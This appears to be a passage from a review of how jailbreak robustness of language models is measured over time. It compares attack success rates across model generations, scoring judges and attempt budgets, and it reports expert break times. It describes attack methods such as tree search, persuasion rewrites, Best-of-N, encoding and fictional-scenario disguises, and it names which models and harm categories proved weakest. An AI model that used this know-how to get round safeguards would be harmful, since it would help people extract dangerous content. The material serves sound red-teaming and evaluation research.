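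In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three generations of Llama, and Qwen from version 1.5 to version 3. For jailbreaks, they used three programs that use a language model to help revise their prompts. They also ran two tests unrelated to refusals. One altered the wording of classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, to make the model give the wrong label. The other gave the model a true and a false answer to see whether it would pick the false one.

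A study that ran the same three adversarial tests on successive models found no consistent improvement in robustness. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it, but did worst on the other two tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were somewhat more robust overall. The Llama 3 models did much worse than earlier Llama models on all three tests, and larger models weren't reliably more robust than smaller ones.

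This conflicts with Huang and colleagues' results for Llama. The two teams used different attacks, questions and judges, so both results may be correct for their own tests. Their results for GPT agree better. Liu and colleagues' pessimistic conclusion about GPT depends partly on the classification and true-or-false tests. A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests has no particular reason to expect it to get better at classifying reworded sentences.

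### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is the most detailed comparison of recent models. Franco attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from cybercrime and child safety to insults and bad financial advice. An uncensored open-weight model wrote most of the attacks. Five judge models from five companies then checked every apparent success, and Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four judges classified the reply as harmful.

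There were four kinds of attack. Tree search tries several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones for up to three steps. Iterative refinement repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to refusals. One-shot persuasion rewrites the request once in a persuasive form, with no feedback from the target. Fixed disguises are well-known, unchanging templates and encodings. A whole tree search counts as one attempt in the table, so the first three rows are effectively success rates per request, but each request went through six fixed disguises, which count as six attempts.

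| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search and persuasion pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst. The pooled attack success rate halved between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then tripled with Fable 5.1. Iterative refinement also succeeded less often on Fable 5 (4.70%) than on Opus 4.8 (7.66%), but Franco ran it on a different portion of the requests for each model and didn't run it on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three regardless of how many judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded, but Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough.

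The comparison with Fable 5.1 has a serious weakness, because Franco tested it some months after the other two and used a newer attacker model, as the old one was no longer the strongest available. The change of attacker may explain why persuasion gained far more than tree search. Persuasion gets only one try, so its success depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while a search can make up for a poor first draft. Franco's argument that a better attacker should raise success about equally for every kind of attack is therefore unconvincing. Franco also points out that tree search succeeded about half as often on child-safety requests with Fable 5.1 as with Fable 5 (5.49% against 10.17%), which a stronger attacker can't explain. That is good evidence that Anthropic improved protection in this category, but it doesn't show that protection against persuasion got worse. Franco hasn't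 run the new attacker on Fable 5, which would settle the matter.

The fall from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is more reliable, because Franco tested them together with the same attacker. It is less clear how much of the fall comes from the model itself. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with separate classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity uses, and the pooled success rate on cybersecurity requests dropped from 9.24% to 0.28%. But these requests make up only about 9% of the set. Without them, the success rate calculated from Franco's counts still falls from about 5.4% to 3.0%, so the cybersecurity classifiers can't be the main explanation.

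Fable 5 also returned text on only 56.1% of the pooled attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Models normally refuse in words, so a filter may have caused at least some of the empty replies. If attempts with empty replies are left out, the gap in success rates between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 nearly disappears for tree search (10.1% and 9.7%) but remains for persuasion (3.1% and 0.7%).

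Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from declining to engage. That is fair, but an empty reply still stops the attack. The adjusted figures also compare different requests. If Fable 5 returned nothing for the most dangerous requests and answered the milder ones, its 9.7% comes from a less dangerous set than the 10.1% for Opus 4.8, and the judges may have been counting less serious failures.

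The three models had different weak points. Pooled attempts to get help developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. Attempts concerning psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, where 21.7% of attempts succeeded. How robust Anthropic's newest model appears therefore depends on which category is tested.

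### Successes came early in the search

In Franco's count, tree search found just over half of its successes at the first of the three steps (247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1).

More than half of the successes came at the first step. If every request had the same small chance of succeeding at each step, only about a third would have, so the requests evidently differ a great deal. Some succeed almost immediately, and most of the others fail at all three steps. Franco infers that further computation brings the attacker diminishing returns. This is probably right for the same program with the same kind of prompt, but three steps are too few to tell what a long search or a person with a new idea would find.

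The finding also limits what the averages can show about how much effort it takes to find an attack. Attacks succeeded on a few percent of requests, and for those requests they took one or two rounds of rewriting on any of these models. Fable 5 had fewer such requests than Opus 4.8, so an attacker with a particular request in mind was more likely to fail against Fable 5.

### 0DIN's catalogue of known jailbreaks

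The company 0DIN pays outside researchers for jailbreaks and other weaknesses they find, and runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5.

The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026, before the test was finished, citing a US government export-control directive. Hall expected the count to rise once access returned. The article doesn't give the size of the catalogue or define what counts as a working jailbreak, so the counts can't be turned into success rates. 0DIN sells a scanner that tests models against known attacks, so it benefits if customers believe old jailbreaks remain a threat. Its report of a steep decline goes somewhat against that interest,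 which makes it a little more believable.

Franco and 0DIN both tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so their results can be put side by side.

| Attacks | Successes on Opus 4.8 | Successes on Fable 5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0DIN's known jailbreaks | 91 | 11 (test cut short) | 88% |
| Franco's fixed disguises | 80 | 17 | 79% |
| Franco's one-shot persuasion | 235 | 33 | 86% |
| Franco's tree search | 667 | 393 | 41% |

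The attacks that couldn't respond to the target lost about four-fifths or more of their successes, while the search, which could respond, lost two-fifths. The gap between fixed and adaptive prompt injections was even wider in Nasr and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 Mini. So the catalogue counts are probably a fair measure of how well old jailbreaks copied from the internet work, but they exaggerate the difficulty for someone willing to adapt them.

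### Patching known attacks

Developers learn about attacks from their own testers, from bounty programmes and from the internet. They can add these attacks to the training data, paired with the refusals they want, or train a filter to recognise them. Before the next release, they can rerun the old attacks to check that none still works. OpenAI describes this kind of regression testing, with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra.

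Blocking public attacks is sensible, since many attackers use whatever they find online. But it can lower the success rate on a fixed set of attacks while doing very little against new ones. Suppose 1,000 attacks work on a model, and 100 of them are public. The developer blocks 95 of the public ones and changes nothing else. A researcher who runs the 100 public attacks on both versions will see the success rate fall from 100% to 5%. But 905 of the 1,000 attacks still work, so an attacker who searches at random among all possible attacks needs only about 10% more tries to find one that works.

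Training a model to refuse one attack can also teach it to refuse similar ones, in which case some of the 900 unpublished attacks would fail too. The fixed set contains none of those 900 attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many would fail. OpenAI also attacked Astra with its latest internal automated attackers. This is a better test of whether the improvements extend to new attacks, if OpenAI runs the same attackers on the older model too.

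Franco's results suggest that Anthropic did more than block exact wordings. The persuasion program wrote new text for every request, so a list of known prompts would not have stopped it, yet its successes on Fable 5 fell by 86%. Anthropic may have trained the model against that general style of attack, or a stricter filter may have caught more of the prompts. Tree search's successes also fell, but by less. So blocking known prompts can't account for the whole difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, although it may account for most of the drop in 0DIN's count.

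Some developers don't seem to patch even public attacks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a public jailbreak made for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. It was one of three attack strategies that required little expertise and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A high success rate with old attacks shows that a model is vulnerable, but a low one could mean either that the model is robust or that the developer has patched those particular attacks.

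### Why the studies disagree

Patching explains part of the disagreement over whether newer models are more robust. Huang and colleagues found that newer models did better against published jailbreak methods, which OpenAI and Meta had time to study. Ford and colleagues had red-teamers write original prompts, and found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may not have been specially prepared for these prompts, did worse than their predecessors.

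How each study defines a successful attack probably matters at least as much. Suppose an older model refuses a request for disinformation, while its successor explains in general terms how such campaigns work. Ford and colleagues' raters might find the explanation mildly harmful, which would raise the success rate. Huang and colleagues' judge would count the attack as a failure unless the explanation fully answered the question. Developers have been trying to make models less quick to refuse, so both teams could be accurately describing the same change in behaviour.

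The studies also tested for different harms. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, more capable models tend to be slightly more robust, but the large improvements come from companies' targeted investment in filters and training. Companies concentrate this investment on a few dangers, such as biological weapons. Disinformation and unethical behaviour, which made up much of Ford and colleagues' test, are less obvious priorities. If so, the same pair of models could show a large improvement on a test of biological misuse and no improvement on a test of everyday misconduct.

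Researchers also don't always know what they are testing. Most of these studies reached commercial models through the developer's or a host's interface, so the results include the effects of any filters in place that day. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biosecurity test change from one day to the next, and takes this as evidence that developers keep modifying the safeguards around them. Two tests of the same model a month apart may therefore be tests of different systems. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers and closed models through their developers' own interfaces. This matches how an attacker would encounter them, but the index therefore compares some models on their own with others combined with any safeguards their developers have added.

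### Attacks the developer has not seen

Researchers can estimate how much of a model's improvement is limited to known attacks by comparing a public attack set with a held-out set, which they keep secret from developers. Suppose both sets succeed 60% of the time on an older model. If the public set succeeds 5% of the time on the newer model and the held-out set 50%, the developer has mostly patched known attacks. If the held-out rate instead drops to 10%, the improvement is general.

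This works only if the two sets are equally good. Researchers could ensure that by gathering a new collection of attacks, dividing it at random, reporting one half to the developer and keeping the other half until the next release. Both halves would have the same advantage on the older model, so any difference between them on the newer one would come from the developer having seen the reported half. The drawback is that researchers would knowingly leave working attacks unreported for months.

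Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the closest thing to a held-out test in regular use. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions and keeps its benchmark items private so that they don't end up in training data. It has tested the safeguards of 54 models against jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical and biological weapons. The rates below are the chance that a single attempt succeeds, for the three newest models with results on both tests in November 2026.

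| Date on the tracker | Developer | Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 18 November 2026 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The three models are dated a day apart, so they show large differences between developers rather than a trend over time. Attacks succeeded about four times as often against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse, and about twice as often on biological misuse. A chart of the whole industry by release date could therefore rise or fall because a different company had released the latest model. It is safer to compare each model with its predecessor from the same company.

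Private attacks also don't stay private forever, because testing a closed model means sending the prompts to its developer's servers, where the company may be able to log and study them. Researchers therefore need a steady supply of new attacks, and they have to run each new batch on the older models too, to check that the batches are equally strong. They can always do this with open-weight models, but companies eventually withdraw their closed models, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison after that.

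Even a perfectly secret set of prompts can show that an improvement extends to attacks the developer hasn't seen, but the set is static, so the prompts don't change when the model refuses. In Franco's tests, attacks that did change kept most of their successes.

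## How scoring and the number of attempts change the measured success rate

Researchers can run the same attacks on two models and still get a misleading comparison if they score the replies differently or allow different numbers of attempts. Several papers from 2026 measure this effect by keeping the models and attacks the same and changing only the scoring or the number of attempts. Some of the resulting gaps in success rate are larger than the differences between model generations that Ford and colleagues or Franco reported.

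### Eight attacks scored in three ways

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight published attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They scored the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. A classifier trained on human preferences gives each reply a risk score. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, scores replies using written instructions from the StrongREJECT benchmark. It gives refusals a zero and rates other replies for how specific and how convincing they are. A reply counts as a success if its combined score is above the middle of the scale.

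The rates below are shares of the 150 combinations of request and model.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by another model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
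| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful attack when scored by keyword matching and the least successful when scored by Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to this attack and found that 31 of them only translated the request back into English. Such a reply is useless to an attacker, but keyword matching counts it as a success because it contains no refusal. Keyword matching also counts gibberish and harmless answers to questions the model misunderstood.

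Keyword matching can also miss real successes, because a model may apologise and then help anyway. On Vicuna, persuasive rewording succeeded on 46 of the 50 requests when scored by keyword matching and on all 50 when scored by Qwen3-30B.

The keyword rule dates from 2023, and StrongREJECT from 2024. Going by the averages in the table, comparing an old result scored by keywords with a new one scored with StrongREJECT would show the attack success rate falling from 68% to 27%, even if the models were identical. There is no standard correction, because the gap varies from one attack to another, and is 93 points for translation but 9 for persuasion.

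Qwen3-30B isn't a perfect reference either. Nguyen and colleagues didn't systematically check its verdicts against human ones. It also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, so it may have counted too many of them as successful.

Replacing the requests can change the measured success rate, much as replacing the judge can. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, some of which asked how adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if answered. If researchers later swap such requests for truly dangerous ones, models will refuse more often and appear more robust.

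### Errors by automated judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human ratings of 6,642 replies from attacked open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. This understates their accuracy across all replies, because the sample contained only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded nearly all the easily recognised plain refusals. But an attack success rate is the share of replies that are flagged, and people rated only about 22% of the flagged replies harmful.

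False alarms matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, and each request gets 50 attempts, about 39.5% of requests will count as broken even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Best-of-N, which Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) described in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, is the attack most exposed to this, because it sends many random variations of a request and needs only one to work. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The correction is rough because it multiplies the success rate for requests by the share of flagged replies that were truly harmful, even though a request with several flagged replies needs only one of them to be harmful.

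Repeated attempts also produce real successes. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 requests without a jailbreak, 100 times each, at a common default setting for randomness. With one reply per request, all three scoring methods had found no successes. With 100 replies, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read the replies informally and estimated about 42%. So the model sometimes answered requests it would normally refuse, but keyword matching gave a rate more than twice the researcher's estimate.

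A stricter judge makes fewer false alarms but can miss more real successes. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, had two judges score the same 12 million replies from a small Qwen model. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of the replies, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 replies from a related run by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. From these labels, Biroli estimates that 14% of the replies Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. But HarmBench caught only 30% of the harmful replies that at least one judge had flagged, while Granite caught 85%.

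Three of the 96 replies that neither judge had flagged were also harmful. About 95% of all replies were unflagged, so the two judges together may have missed more harmful replies than they caught. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, however.

Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If an attack's true success rate is α, the measured rate is on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

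where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on one model but 90% and 30% on the other. Newer GPT and Claude models refuse outright less often than their predecessors, so a judge may well make different mistakes on them.

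### Choosing the settings of an attack

Most automated attacks have settings, such as which template to use or how many rounds of rewriting to allow. Researchers often publish only the result for the best setting, or reuse a setting that worked well on an older model. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposes two extra measures.

The variant sensitivity measure is the gap between the best and the average success rate, divided by the best:

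(best − average) / best.

Suppose an attack has three settings and a researcher tries each on the same ten requests. Setting A succeeds on requests 1 to 6, B on 6 to 8, and C on 7 to 9. The success rates are 60%, 30% and 30%, and their average is 40%, so variant sensitivity is (60 − 40) / 60, or 0.33. A value of zero means all the settings work equally well.

Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. In the example, the three settings together succeed on requests 1 to 9, so union coverage is 90%, compared with 60% for the best setting alone.

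In tests of PAIR on Mistral-7B, the best of nine settings succeeded on 69% of 100 requests and the average setting on 39.7%, giving a variant sensitivity of 0.425. At least one setting succeeded on 88% of the requests (the union coverage). Maple and colleagues also tried 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a code through examples and then sends the request in that code. On Mistral-7B, the best setting reached 81%, the average was 15.9%, and union coverage was 100%.

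This second attack shows that reusing a setting from one model on another can be misleading. The setting that reached an 81% success rate on Mistral-7B reached 1% on Llama-3.1-8B. Another setting reached 17% on Llama, and all 36 together reached 43%. Anyone who tested Llama with only the Mistral setting would have concluded that it was almost immune. Researchers who test a new model with only the setting used on its predecessor will exaggerate the improvement.

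Both measures depend on which settings the researchers include. Adding many ineffective settings lowers the average and so raises variant sensitivity, even though the attack hasn't changed. In the code attack, the best setting on every model left all 26 letters unchanged, so it didn't encode the request. The average may therefore be low more because small models can't read the code than because they resist the attack.

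Union coverage also gives an attack more chances at each request, since trying 36 settings takes 36 attempts. Maple and colleagues don't report how well the best setting would do with 36 attempts. Some of the gain may come from repetition alone, and some from the judge having 36 chances to make a mistake. Maple and colleagues argue that the best setting alone may miss requests that other settings break. They say this in reply to the objection that the best rate is what matters to an attacker, and it is a good reason to report union coverage, provided that researchers also report how many attempts it took.

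### Equal numbers of attempts

Published comparisons often give one attack far more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2023 comparison on Llama 2 that reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for a well-known gradient attack. The 89% figure used the best of 392 replies to each request, while the 31% figure used a single reply.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attacks that need no access to a model's parameters, and limited each to the same number of calls to the target model. Every reply from the target counts as one call, including refusals and blocked replies. For four of the attacks, the table shows the share of 100 requests on which each succeeded, averaged over five target models. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside another task. Tree search is the method that did best in Franco's tests.

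| Calls allowed per request | ReNeLLM | Tree search | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

Best-of-N succeeds less often than tree search at up to 10 calls, matches it at 30, and succeeds more often at 100. PAIR is ahead of Best-of-N at 5 calls but far behind it at 100. On a different set of 200 requests, eight simple, fixed templates that disguise requests as computer code succeeded 90.7% of the time on average, a higher rate than six of the seven attacks that use a language model to write prompts.

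Some of Best-of-N's late gains may be false alarms by the automated judge, because He and colleagues counted a request as broken as soon as the judge flagged one reply. They checked that the general pattern didn't depend on a few unusual requests, but that check can't detect the judge's mistakes.

For trends over time, the change within each column matters more than the ranking. Against the same models, Best-of-N succeeds on 9.2% of requests with one call and 78.6% with 100. If testers made more attempts per request over the years, models would appear to get much less robust. Stricter judges make models appear more robust, so when two studies differ in both the number of attempts and the strictness of the judge, it is hard to tell even which way the comparison is biased.

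Even with equal budgets, the choice of attack can determine whether a newer model appears more or less robust than an older one. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in 2025. With 100 calls, the same 200 requests and the same judge, tree search succeeded on 85.0% of requests against GPT-4o and 22.5% against gpt-oss-120b. Best-of-N succeeded on 54.5% against GPT-4o and 71.0% against gpt-oss-120b.

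The number of calls to the target doesn't measure an attack's total effort, because the attack may also call a model to write its prompts. To succeed on 60% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one call to the target but used about 17 calls to the model writing its prompts. PAIR needed 13 calls to the target but used only about 7 to its own model. He and colleagues prefer to count calls to the target because outsiders can observe them directly and because companies limit and monitor them. That count suits an attacker who fears losing an account, but it is a poor measure of effort if the attacker runs the target on his own computer.

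Nguyen and colleagues also found that two attacks switched rank when the limit on replies changed. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites requests succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 replies per request, while DeepInception succeeded 32% of the time with one. When both had at most five replies, DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. For this second comparison, the researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

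### Why repeated attempts don't follow a simple formula

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. This may be roughly true for one request, but an attack success rate is usually an average over many requests, some of which are much easier to get answered than others.

Suppose the average chance of success per attempt is 1%. Every request could have a 1% chance, or a tenth of the requests could have a 9.1% chance and the rest 0.1%.

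| Attempts per request | Share of requests broken if all are at 1% | Share broken if they are unequal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 67% |

When some requests are easier to break than others, the easy ones break early. Almost all the later attempts then go to requests with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, but the formula still uses 1%. The formula is also wrong in reverse. A tester who sees 19% of requests broken after 100 attempts each would calculate a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt, a fifth of the true average.

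Two models can therefore look equally robust after one attempt and very different after 100. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect within a single model, Llama 2, when they varied how randomly it chose its words. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the randomness. Many requests that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance of success, while others that had often succeeded did so less frequently.

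Hughes and colleagues proposed a formula for the whole curve based on their Best-of-N results:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where ASR is the share of requests broken within N attempts, and a and b are numbers fitted to each model. This is a power law. With natural logarithms, a = 4.6 and b = 0.5, the success rate is 1% after one attempt, 63% after 100 and 95.5% after 10,000. If the formula is right, testers can run a small number of attempts and predict the result of many more. Hughes and colleagues used it to forecast success rates from a tenth as many samples. They noted, however, that the data for some models, such as GPT-4o, curved slightly away from the formula, and that fewer false positives from their classifier would allow a better test of it.

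Biroli tested this idea with up to 10,000 variations of each of 400 requests on two small Qwen models, and found no fixed power law. The test uses the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, which is almost equal to −log(ASR) once most requests have broken. Under a fixed power law, ten times as many attempts should then always divide that share by the same factor. On the larger model, that factor instead kept increasing. Judging by the slope of the curve, it would be about 2 near 30 attempts and nearly 8 near 3,000. The increase appeared with both judges.

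Biroli attributes this to how difficulty varies across requests. A fixed power law requires enough extremely hard requests to keep slowing the attacker down no matter how many attempts are made. In Biroli's data, such requests are too rare, because the logarithms of the success chances roughly follow a bell curve. A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts will therefore predict that too many requests survive 10,000 attempts. On the larger Qwen model with Granite's verdicts, the power law's predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about two, compared with about 1.2 for Biroli's own formula.

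Other researchers have reported that the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. When only the hardest request is left, the curve shows only that request's chance of staying unbroken on each further attempt. For the smaller Qwen model, this point came after roughly 100 attempts with Granite as the judge. But on the 20 hardest requests, Granite counted 97 successes that HarmBench didn't, and only two of them were harmful, so that part of the curve mostly measured Granite's mistakes.

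Biroli's results come from small models, and most of the tests added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request instead of changing its text. A smaller test with changed text supported the same general model. The results don't cover attackers who learn from each failure, and the exact numbers won't carry over to commercial systems. The warning about extrapolation probably will, because it depends mainly on some requests succeeding more easily than others.

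### What has to stay constant

To compare attack success rates from different years, researchers need to keep at least the following the same:

- the requests, and the way the study averages over them;
- the definition of success and the version of the judge, with people checking a sample of replies from each model;
- whether the rate counts attempts or requests, how many attempts each request gets, and when the search stops;
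- the attack program, the model that writes its prompts, and the effort spent on adjusting its settings to each target;
- the access the attacker has, and the target's instructions and randomness settings, unless those are what the study is meant to compare.

The attempts also have to differ. If the prompt never changes and the model always gives the same reply, 100 attempts reveal no more than one. As a quick check, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means nearly every attempt produced a new reply.

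If researchers save every reply in order, they can later rescore the replies with a new judge or calculate the success rate for fewer attempts. But they can't run more attempts on a model that has been withdrawn, so they can compare it with newer models only up to the number of attempts in the original test.

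## How long experts need to break successive systems

People can find attacks that automated searches miss, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' competition. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own experts attack AI systems and records how long they take, which is a fairly direct measure of how hard attacks are to find.

### How AISI tests safeguards

AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to get answers that break the developer's own policies. The companies they work with sometimes give them access to a model before its release, or to a version with different safeguards from the public one. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate, harmful information, rather than a trick that makes a model say one toxic thing.

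The testers report successful attacks to the company and may attack again after it tries to fix the weakness. OpenAI describes such an arrangement for its safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI began testing these safeguards in May 2025 and continues to test them across launches. A published time therefore applies to the version the testers attacked, and the public version may already block that attack.

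### Ten minutes and seven hours

The main comparison in AISI's trends report is between two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each. This took 10 minutes on the older system, because an already public attack worked, and over seven hours on the newer one, where the expert had to develop a new attack. AISI reported this as a roughly fortyfold difference in expert effort. By the time of the report, AISI had also broken every other system it had tested.

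If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, breaking the older system cost about $33 and breaking the newer one about $1,400. The higher cost might deter a curious individual but is unlikely to deter an organised group. Only the first attacker has to pay it, because if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other people can use it within minutes until the company blocks it. AISI's expert used a published jailbreak to break the older system.

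An attack succeeded in this comparison if the system complied with a high share of requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. The expert needed seven hours to make the newer system comply. The comparison doesn't show how useful the answers were, and AISI warns that compliance may not indicate the actual risk, because the answers could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

### Differences between requests, developers and kinds of access

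Davies gives more break times in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, and its written summary adds a ratio for open-weight models. The times differ widely even between models of about the same age.

| What differed | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date (biological misuse on both systems) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Type of request, on one model | 10 minutes (other misuse) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) | about 30 |
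| Developer, among the latest models | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |
| Open or closed weights | no time given | no time given | about 15 |

The time needed to break a single model differs between types of request almost as much as it differs between the two systems released six months apart. The choice of request can therefore hide a trend or create a false one. A tester who tried biological misuse on an older model and some other misuse on a newer one might need 10 minutes both times and conclude that nothing had improved.

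Davies thinks this is partly why jailbreaking is so hard for outsiders to follow. A company may report strong resistance to biological misuse when it releases a model, and people may post offensive output from the same model within days, and both can be accurate. AISI also found gaps within a single category, where systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

According to AISI, some types of misuse may be easier to block because they resemble fewer legitimate activities. A company that refuses nearly all requests about enhancing a dangerous virus will annoy a small number of researchers, but if it refused nearly all requests about breaking into computers, it would lose many customers who are security professionals and break into systems to protect their clients.

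AISI attributes the variation between developers partly to how much each one invests in defences and which products it chooses to protect most strongly. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some very recent systems.

The open-weight figure measures something slightly different from the others, because the attacker can remove the trained refusals instead of looking for a jailbreak. Still, AISI found that open-weight models took about as long to break as less well-defended closed models, or as well-defended ones attacked outside their most protected category. So for many kinds of misuse, keeping the weights private had so far added little to the time an expert needed.

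In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI claims only that the expert time needed to discover jailbreaks is increasing "for certain models and categories of harmful requests". The fortyfold figure comes from one of the most heavily defended categories, so it is probably near the upper end of the increases across the industry.

### What a comparison of two systems can support

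AISI doesn't explain why it chose these two systems or say whether the same company made both. This matters because the latest models from different developers differ about tenfold. If the older system came from a company with weak safeguards and the newer one from a company with strong safeguards, a tenfold gap between companies and a fourfold improvement over time would produce the fortyfold difference.

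Luck also affects how long a search takes. Suppose an expert has the same small chance of finding an attack in every minute of searching. If two systems are equally robust, the chance that the search on the newer one takes at least *r* times as long as the search on the older one is

1 / (1 + *r*).

Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, so the chance is 1/43, or about 2.3%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, unless AISI picked this pair out of many because the gap was so large. But the size of the gap is very uncertain. Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the average search times is about 1.1 to 1,600. If ten experts had separately attacked each system and their average times had shown the same ratio, the interval would be about 17 to 100.

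The assumption also fits the older system badly, because the expert there started from a public attack. The 10 minutes exclude the time somebody else spent inventing it. In the extreme case, an expert starting from nothing would need seven hours on either system, and the fortyfold gap would be due entirely to the published attack on the older one. Ten minutes is still the right figure for someone who copies attacks from the internet. But it is far too low as a measure of how hard it was to invent an attack on the older system, so it overstates how much that difficulty has increased.

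Improvement among the attackers biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Davies reports that whenever defenders made progress over AISI's two years of testing, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. If the testers had become twice as fast between the two tests, the original team would have needed over 14 hours on the newer system, and the measured fortyfold rise would correspond to a true rise of about eightyfold. In general,

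measured rise in time = true rise in difficulty / growth in the attackers' speed.

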